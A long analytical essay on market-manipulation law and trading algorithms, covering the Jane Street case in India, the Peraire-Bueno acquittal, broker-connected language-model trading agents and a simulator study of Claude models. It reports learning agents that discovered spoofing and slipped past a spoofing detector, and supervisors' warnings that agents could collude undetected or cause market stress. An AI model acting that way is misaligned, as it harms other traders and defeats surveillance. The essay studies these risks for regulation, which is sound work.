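In the United States, a CFTC rule in force since 2011 bans manipulative schemes in futures and commodities that traders carry out intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring an obvious risk. Prosecutors of a learning agent's owner could argue that the risk of manipulation is now obvious, because published research describes agents that learn to manipulate when they can display large orders and observe the reaction. A firm that gives an agent these abilities and never checks how it uses them has a weak excuse.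 A firm that checked honestly and missed something would not be reckless.

Lawmakers could instead penalise the failure to test a trading agent. This is easier to prove than a state of mind, and a regulator can act before anyone loses money. The test has to run in a simulator that reacts to the agent's orders. It should also measure other traders' losses as well as check for spoofing, because Byrd's corrected agents passed his spoofing detector while other traders still lost heavily.

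The best argument against new liability is that firms already have duties to control their trading algorithms. EU rules in force since 2018 require firms to test algorithms before using them and after any substantial update, to monitor them in real time, and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Firms must also run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, and the software flags a suspicious pattern whether a person, a fixed program or a learning agent produced it. The rules require the firm to investigate, and once it has, it must stop the program or become a knowing participant. On this view, a new offence would add little and would create uncertainty for honest market makers.

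Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, object that model-risk rules for financial firms assume fixed algorithms that are validated once, whereas learning systems keep changing. They propose monitoring modules that run alongside each model and enforce limits within milliseconds, and further checks by the firm, regulators and independent auditors. Their criticism applies more to American guidance for banks than to the EU's trading rules, which already require real-time monitoring. Still, an agent that learns a little every day may change completely even if no single update is substantial enough to trigger a new test.

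The argument from existing duties is also weaker in the United States, because the CFTC's duty to supervise applies to firms registered with it, and many firms that trade only their own money need not register. The agency proposed testing requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020. In Europe, existing duties combined with fines based on effects probably cover most cases. In American futures markets, a testing duty for unregistered firms would close more of the gap than a new definition of spoofing, and regulators could use the existing recklessness rule against firms that ignored the results.

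### Whether misleading a machine is deception

A fraud conviction requires deception, and these schemes often deceive programs. Ripple saw no problem with this, and counted testimony that large orders had tricked algorithms as evidence that Coscia's scheme was material, meaning capable of influencing a decision. One of the firms using the algorithms lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another probably lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

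*United States v. Peraire-Bueno* had a different outcome. The case concerns Ethereum, a network on which computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions to a public ledger. Some trading bots look for large pending purchases, buy the same token first and sell it after the purchase has raised the price. Prosecutors alleged that in April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran validators, offered purchases as bait. The bots bought thinly traded tokens, expecting to resell them at once. A service called a relay hides a block's contents until the validator has committed to it, but a bug in the relay let the brothers see the bots' transactions early. They then replaced their purchases with sales, so the bots bought the brothers' tokens and had nobody to sell to. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

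A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and the related charges. Toon (2026) reported in *Code is Law* that she found they had made no material misrepresentation. The brothers had sent the relay some false data, but Chowdhary (2026) wrote in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that it did not affect what the relay did. The acquittal is almost certainly final, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlocked jury.

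Under the ruling, it may still be possible to defraud a machine. The defence would have had a harder case if the false data had changed the relay's behaviour, as a false buy order changes a market maker's quotes. Clarke also relied on the setting, calling Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as noting that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against their conduct. Coscia had traded on such a market. When a futures exchange bans spoofing, other traders can take an order to imply a wish to trade, but it is harder to say what a transaction on Ethereum implies.

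Toon reports that Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction also failed for lack of a material misrepresentation, and his convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation failed because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) notes that, although the platform's code was said to allow what he did, the court did not consider the code relevant to whether he had unlawfully manipulated prices on other platforms.

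Legislators can settle part of the question, as Britain's did in the Fraud Act 2006, which provides that a person can make a false representation to a machine, with or without human involvement. But that provision would not cover Timber Hill's robot, which received accurate information about every trade and responded badly to it. Section 9(a)(2) and Article 12 suit such cases better than fraud law does, because neither requires a false statement.

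## India's case against Jane Street

India's securities regulator, SEBI, accuses Jane Street, an American firm that trades its own money with algorithms, of manipulating a share index with real trades. SEBI alleges that the firm bought bank shares to hold the index up while building a much larger position in options that would gain when the index fell. Jane Street denies this and says it was doing ordinary arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. SEBI issued its interim order on 3 July 2025 without a hearing, and no tribunal has decided whether the firm manipulated the index.

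### The alleged pattern

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell it at a fixed price. Options on an index pay out according to the index's closing value on the day they expire, so calls gain when the index rises and puts gain when it falls.

*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, contains the full 105-page order. SEBI began its inquiry in April 2024, after the press reported on a lawsuit in which Jane Street complained that others were using its Indian options trading strategies. Most of the order concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and the main example is from 17 January 2024, an options expiry day.

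The index opened that day at 46,574, down from 48,125, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. It climbed to 47,177 in the first eight minutes and closed at 46,064. SEBI describes Jane Street's trading in two stages. The options figure is a cash equivalent, meaning the value of an index holding that would gain or lose as much as the options if the index moved slightly.

| Time | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
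|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth | Added a position equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth | Closed part of the position and held the rest until expiry |
| Result for the day | Lost 0.6 billion rupees | Gained 7.3 billion rupees |

In the first eight minutes, for example, the firm bought puts with a strike price of 47,200 for 159 to 290 rupees each. They were worth 1,135 rupees each just before the close.

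SEBI argues that this works because the options market is far larger than the market that determines the index. Options turnover that day, in cash-equivalent terms, was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and many of them judged the options' value from the index without trading the shares. SEBI says that the morning purchases kept calls expensive and puts cheap, and that Jane Street knew it would soon sell the shares again, while the other traders did not. If SEBI is right, the index gave options traders a false signal, as order-book imbalance can give a market maker.

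SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. It alleges that on three other days the firm used a different one, "extended marking the close", in which it traded heavily in the shares and futures late on an expiry day to push the closing index towards the level that suited its options. In February 2025 NSE warned the firm, on SEBI's instructions, to avoid large options positions and this kind of trading. SEBI says the firm traded this way again on three days in May 2025, this time with the Nifty 50 index. On 15 May it bought 49 billion rupees of share futures in the last two hours while holding options that gained if the index rose.

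### The sums, the rules and the sanctions

SEBI examined trading from January 2023 to March 2025, when Jane Street made 433 billion rupees on index options and lost about 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI took the 30 days on which the firm made the most from Bank Nifty options, kept only the expiry days, and narrowed those further by examining the trading minute by minute. Adding one day from an earlier review brought the total to 18 days.

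SEBI impounded 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million (Fortune, 2025), as unlawful gains. This is almost exactly the firm's options profit on those 18 days (44.7 billion) plus its profit on the three days in May (3.7 billion). SEBI doesn't seem to have subtracted the firm's losses of about 2 billion on the shares and futures.

The order relies on the SEBI Act's ban on manipulative devices and on two clauses of SEBI's regulations against fraudulent and unfair trading. One clause covers knowingly creating a false or misleading appearance of trading. The other covers manipulating the price of a security, including influencing a benchmark price, and does not mention knowledge. Neither clause requires a cancelled order, so both can apply to real trades, as Europe's Article 12 can. The second clause has the same weakness Judge Webster saw in the Norwegian ban, because any large purchase of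 bank shares influences a bank index.

SEBI also barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market. Under SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), the bar ended once the firm put the money in escrow, which it did in July 2025. The firm must still avoid the alleged trading patterns, and the exchanges must monitor its positions until the case ends. As of October 2026, the firm had not resumed trading in India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

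### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). The index price implied by options can differ from the cost of the underlying shares. When the implied price is higher, an arbitrageur buys the shares and sells the index through options, by selling calls and buying puts. SEBI describes these same trades. On Jane Street's view, any price rise the purchases caused was ordinary market impact.

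The firm had told SEBI in August 2024 that it made the trades to "manage overall delta", meaning to adjust its exposure to moves in the index. In its order, SEBI dismissed this as a bland statement that did not address its evidence. SEBI pointed to the scale of the purchases, their reversal within hours and the loss they made. It argued that the purchases had no economic purpose of their own, so the firm had most likely made them to move the index.

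In October 2026 Jane Street's lawyer, Darius Khambata, added that the bank shares had risen or fallen regardless of what the firm did, and had sometimes risen while it was selling. This does not show that the firm's trades had no effect on prices. ICICI Bank fell by 0.6% on the morning of 17 January while Jane Street accounted for 23% of the purchases, but it might have fallen further without those purchases.

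### The dispute over documents

The hearings at the Securities Appellate Tribunal have so far been about which documents SEBI must hand over. Jane Street's appeal does not challenge the interim order itself, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026).

On 4 September 2026, Jane Street told the tribunal that surveillance reports by NSE in November 2024 and by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later had found no evidence of manipulation. Khambata also said that NSE could not establish in 48 instances that the firm's share trading had influenced the index (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). He wanted to see the complaint that led SEBI to set up a new team in December 2024, and SEBI's correspondence with NSE.

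If the reports found what he says, they matter because they covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January. They did not cover the trading in May 2025 or two of the three earlier days on which SEBI alleges marking the close. In its February 2025 warning letter, NSE called the pattern fraudulent and manipulative at first sight, but SEBI had told NSE to send the letter, so it is poor evidence that the exchange had changed its mind.

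SEBI's lawyer, Gaurav Joshi, replied on 6 October that the firm was trying to delay the case and had still not answered the interim order. He said SEBI had given the firm more than 10 GB of data and would probably withdraw the order if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market. He also said the investigation was continuing and SEBI had not yet issued a formal notice of charges.

The parties also disagree about the trading records. SEBI has supplied prices, quantities and times but removed the names of the traders on the other side, its lawyer said at a hearing reported in Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). SEBI considers the names irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. But its case depends on the claim that Jane Street misled options traders, many of them small investors. That claim would be harder to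 support if most of the firm's counterparties were professionals who also watched the shares.

On 21 October, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). News reports up to early December mention no ruling.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

In both accounts, the firm bought shares and sold the index through options at the same time. The accounts differ on whether it would still have bought the shares if no options trader had reacted to the purchases.

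SEBI's argument that the purchases made no sense by themselves does not settle this, because one side of an arbitrage rarely makes sense without the other. The shares in an arbitrage lose money whenever the index falls, and the options offset the loss. A better test is whether the shares were cheap relative to the options when the firm bought them. SEBI's price table allows a rough check for the first eight minutes. Buying a call and selling a put, both with a strike price of 47,000, amounts to buying the index at 47,000 plus the price of the call minus the price of the put.

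| End of minute | Index | Price implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

At the end of the first minute, the options implied an index level more than 1% above the price of the shares, a large gap for an arbitrageur. These prices are from last trades, which may be some seconds apart. The index then rose towards the level the options already implied. Over the same minutes, the 47,000 call fell from 480 to 308 rupees, although SEBI's account is that the rising index was making calls expensive. SEBI could reply that calls would have fallen further without the purchases.

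The size of the positions is harder for Jane Street to explain. In an arbitrage the two sides are roughly equal, so one gains what the other loses. The firm's share and futures purchases came to about 14% of the options position it added that morning, and under 7% in the first eight minutes. The rest of the options position was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is lawful, and Jane Street could say that the shares were too thinly traded to offset it, since the firm already accounted for 15 to 25% of trading in most of them. But it would still have to explain why it was the largest buyer of the shares while betting on a fall.

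The timing of the trades also counts against the arbitrage account. The firm built nearly three-quarters of its options position after 9:22, when the gap had almost closed, so it needs to show that the gap reopened. It began selling the shares at 11:49, yet its short exposure through the expiring options kept growing, from 394 billion rupees to 466 billion at 13:53. Some of that growth may have been automatic, because an option's sensitivity to the index changes as the index moves. But a firm that held the shares to offset its options would not normally sell them while the exposure was growing.

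The reversal alone is weaker evidence of manipulation than SEBI suggests. An arbitrageur whose options expire at the close no longer needs the shares it held against them, so it has to sell them that day, ideally near the close. Unwinding an earlier hedge could also explain some of the firm's late trading on the days when it allegedly marked the close. Its holdings at the start of each of those days would show whether it had such a hedge.

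It is also unclear how far the purchases moved the index. SEBI added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. For ICICI Bank, this attributed a rise of 1,653 rupees to Jane Street and a fall of 1,659 to everyone else. The share cost about 990 rupees, and its price moved by 6. Suppose sellers trading at a bid of 990.00 alternate with one buyer trading at an ask of 990.05. After a thousand rounds, SEBI's method would attribute a rise of 50 rupees to the buyer, though the bid and ask hadn't moved. The method shows that Jane Street was an impatient buyer, but it can't show how far the firm moved the price.

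The square-root rule gives a more plausible estimate of how much the firm moved the index. Its morning purchases were about 6% of the day's turnover in the shares and their futures. With the constant estimated for Apple and a typical daily move of 1 to 2%, they would have raised the index by roughly 80 to 160 points. That rise would be worth 0.5 to 1.1 billion rupees on an options position this large, so the firm would have had a real motive under SEBI's theory. But even if the afternoon sales brought a similar gain, the two together would explain only a sixth to a third of the day's options profit. Most of the rest would have come from a fall in the index that the firm did not cause, yet SEBI has impounded the entire profit.

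SEBI began with the days on which the options had made the most money, so the pattern may look more reliable than it is. It would help to compare these with expiry days on which the firm made the same trades and lost money, and with days that had a wide gap but no large options position. The firm's code could be more informative than either. An arbitrage program would buy shares when the gap exceeded its costs, whereas a program built to manipulate the index would need some estimate of how its purchases moved it. SEBI infers from the repetition that the firm designed its trading systems to reverse the purchases, but it does not cite the code.

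### Prrsaar Sampada

On 16 September 2026 SEBI issued a similar interim order against a small broker, Prrsaar Sampada, and a related firm, Chaubara Eats. The order froze 281 million rupees of alleged gains and barred both firms and four people from the market until they deposit the money, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The alleged trading took place between December 2025 and June 2026 in 23 shares, mostly smaller and less liquid ones. Surveillance systems had flagged Prrsaar because it made unusually large profits on share options while losing money on futures on the same shares.

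SEBI alleges that the firms placed large options orders above and below the market price, then alternately bought and sold futures, moving the price until the options orders filled on good terms. Prrsaar stopped trading its own money after NSE questioned it in February and March, and investigators later found a similar pattern at Chaubara. These allegations, too, have not yet been tested at a hearing. The sequence may make them easier to judge than those against Jane Street, because a trader who hedges options with futures normally trades the futures after the options orders have filled.

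## Language-model trading agents and the supervisors' response

Each trading program in the earlier cases and experiments did one job, which it was programmed to do or learned by trading. In 2026 several brokers began letting customers hand their accounts to a language model, a general-purpose program trained on vast amounts of text. A customer describes a goal in ordinary words, and the model decides which orders to place and cancel. Its training text probably covered spoofing in some detail, including the fact that it is illegal, but the model may never have been trained on trading profit. It is therefore unclear how far the findings about learning agents apply to it.

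### Brokers that accept orders from agents

Most of the services appeared within four months, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The American brokerage Public began rolling one out on 31 March. Robinhood followed on 27 May, first for shares and soon after for options. Coinbase introduced one for cryptocurrency on 11 June, and SoFi launched its own later that month.

Robinhood treats a connected agent as a third party's tool. It tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit these agents, and that the customer bears all the risk of their trades.

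On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about such services. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether current rules can apply to agents at all. They argued that calling agents third-party tools could let brokers avoid the usual investor protections. They also worried that many agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at once. They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025, and gave Atkins until 31 July to respond.

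The lawmakers mentioned market integrity, but most of their questions were about who protects the customer. A single retail account is usually too small to move the price of a heavily traded share, but it could move the price of a thinly traded one, as happened in the Timber Hill case.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that professional traders doubt agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

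### Two language models in a simulated market

A broker that does not supervise an agent can still check the agent's orders before they reach the market. Nandi and colleagues built the simulator TradeGauntlet to test such checks. They ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, two language models from Anthropic.

Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute the model received the order book, its own waiting orders, its trades and the reasons any orders were rejected, and replied with new orders. It had one of two legitimate tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker without going more than 30 lots long or short. In half the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

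In some sessions, the only order check was a limit on the account's position. In others, a basic set of checks rejected any limit order that was more than twice the size of the usual queue at the best price, would give the account orders at more than two prices on the same side, or would trade against one of the account's own orders. A fuller set also capped the total size of the account's waiting orders on each side. Sonnet traded only without these checks or with the fuller set. After each session, a surveillance program looked for three patterns associated with spoofing and for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself.

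Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku bought about 60% of them. In market making, every alert was for a self-match. The table leaves out the basic checks, which applied only to Haiku and also ended its self-matches. The last column shows the number of lots that the model both bought and sold.

| Model | Reminder | Order checks | Sessions | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided trades (lots) |
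|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | None | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | No | Fuller set | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | Yes | None | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | Yes | Fuller set | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | No | None | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | No | Fuller set | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Haiku | Yes | None | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | Yes | Fuller set | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

A market maker can easily trade with itself by accident. Suppose it has a sell order at 100.02. If the price rises and it posts a buy order at 100.03 without cancelling the sell order, the two orders trade with each other. Wash traders do this deliberately, but carelessness is the more likely explanation here because a self-match earns the account nothing.

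The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trades by about 15%, averaged over sessions with and without the reminder. Most of that loss probably had little to do with self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the checks rejected, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, because Sonnet tended to quote at several, and only 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders. Nine exceeded the cap on total size. A broker that wanted only to prevent self-matches could use that check alone and would probably lose much less trading. The loss of genuine trading may also be below 15%, because the count of two-sided trades may include lots that Sonnet sold to itself.

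With the reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in two unchecked sessions instead of ten, with no clear loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, but with the reminder its two-sided trades fell by 2.8 lots on average. It also sent at least one reply the simulator could not read in 45 of 360 market-making sessions, compared with 4 of 360 without the reminder. A broker in Robinhood's position may not control the agent's instructions, but it can reject an order.

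### Why no spoofing alerts is weak evidence

Neither model triggered a spoofing alert in any session. Under the fuller checks, one of the spoofing alerts could not have occurred. It requires displayed orders that add up to at least three times the usual queue, and the checks stop an account from displaying more than twice the usual queue. Nandi and colleagues point this out and warn against treating an absence of alerts as proof of compliance.

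The 600 sessions without checks are more informative, but in some of them prices did not react to displayed orders, so spoofing would have gained nothing. Sonnet made markets in only 60 sessions without checks. Finding no spoofing in 60 independent sessions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. These sessions were not independent, because they reused 15 price paths.

The models also had little opportunity to discover manipulation. They made 12 decisions per session and could not carry lessons from one session to the next, whereas Byrd's agent learned to spoof by training on its own profits. Nandi and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which a customer might well leave on. A firm that trained a language model further on its trading results could get an agent that behaves very differently.

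The simulated market was also simple. A rule moved the background quotes in response to the order book, so the models had no other learning traders to mislead. No one tried to mislead the models either, so the simulation did not test how a language model would react to false orders. Language-model agents may be easier to deceive through the text they read, which is why *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* and *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested them with planted news.

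In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues described the simulator and its surveillance rules to Sonnet and asked it directly for a manipulative schedule of orders that would profit from the price reaction without setting off an alert. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. It replied that the task called for a spoofing schedule designed to evade surveillance and offered to help with detection instead.

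The researchers never reworded the request, so the 240 refusals are closer to one observation than to 240. The request also made its purpose plain, whereas a customer is more likely to ask an agent to make money. The agent would then have to recognise for itself that a particular order was misleading. Sonnet's refusal is good evidence that it recognises an explicit request for spoofing, but little evidence of how it would act on a general instruction to earn a profit.

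If one model refuses, people can still use other tools, and an automated search found strategies that the surveillance rules missed. A statistical detector caught all of those strategies, but it had been trained on similar ones. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker, so a firm that relied on it would have to investigate many false alerts.

According to a review by Nandi and colleagues, other researchers have tested language models' judgments about market abuse and whether the models keep to risk limits. ReguSim, one of the simulators the review describes, separates a trader's reasoning from its orders and from the enforcement of the rules. But its prices do not depend on what the agent does, and every accepted order trades in full. An agent in such a market might break a rule, but it could not profit by changing what another trader infers from its orders.

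### What supervisors have observed

The Bank of England has said more about trading agents than most supervisors. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of that committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

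Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that by June 2026 trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Her speech gives no example of an agent manipulating a market or causing a sharp price move.

In November, the committee similarly considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

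A news report carried by Euronext cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. In research published in October 2026, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms behave, examined the more useful question of how much freedom firms gave their agents.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
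| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. The shares cover financial services in general, so an agent that acts within restrictions might answer customers' questions rather than trade. The figures fit Breeden's description but do not show how many agents send orders to a market.

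### What supervisors think could happen

The Bank's main concern is herding, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way. Breeden said that this could amplify price swings in markets already under stress, especially if the agents drift from their original objectives. The Financial Policy Committee added in November that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

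Herding, unlike adversarial order flow, does not require anyone to mislead others, but it could make misleading orders more effective. Such orders were more effective in Wang and Wellman's simulated market when most traders read the order book. If thousands of customers' agents ran on a few similar language models, a signal that fooled one agent might also fool many of the others.

Supervisors have also raised the risk of manipulation itself. In a 2024 speech for the Bank of England, Breeden asked whether trading models that interact in unpredictable ways could produce "sophisticated forms of manipulation", though she did not think the risks yet called for new system-wide policy. The committee went further in its April 2025 report on AI, warning that a trading model might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. Of the Bank's warnings, this is the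 closest to what happened in simulations, where agents learned to move prices for profit. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* highlighted the report's warning about correlated behaviour instead.

Hall has concentrated on collusion. In May 2024 he warned that "deep trading agents", which their human colleagues might not fully understand, could collude undetected, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He added that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In November 2026 he said that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Simulations give some support to the concern about collusion. Dou's speculators coordinated without communicating, although the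 evidence that Cartea and colleagues' market makers did so was mixed.

### Tests and safeguards

The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, citing the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

One of these projects is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. It has language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which features of their design cause herding. A study of misleading orders would also need agents that can see one another's orders and a market in which those orders affect prices.

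Breeden suggested that the simulations could also test safeguards. One is to write public policy goals into an agent's objectives, much as Byrd did with his spoofing detector. Another is a switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty models cause a crash. Such a switch would do little against ordinary spoofing like Coscia's, because the gain from each round is too small to trigger it.

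Breeden also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. Order checks would then matter more, because they work at the agent's speed. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Records of these details would help an investigator who suspected manipulation, particularly if the firm also kept the agent's written instructions.

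The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* reports Hall's argument that markets already have rules for human traders and that the task is to apply them successfully to AI agents. American and European regulators have taken a similar position. CFTC staff advised firms in December 2024 that their existing obligations apply whether they use AI directly or through a supplier. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in May 2024 that an investment firm's management remains responsible for decisions made by AI tools as well as by people. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that regulators are also adopting AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

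Both statements predate the brokers' 2026 services, and they fit a firm that chooses its own AI tools. They are harder to apply when a customer connects an agent that the broker neither chose nor audited. The broker can say it only passed on the customer's orders, and the customer can say the model decided to place them.
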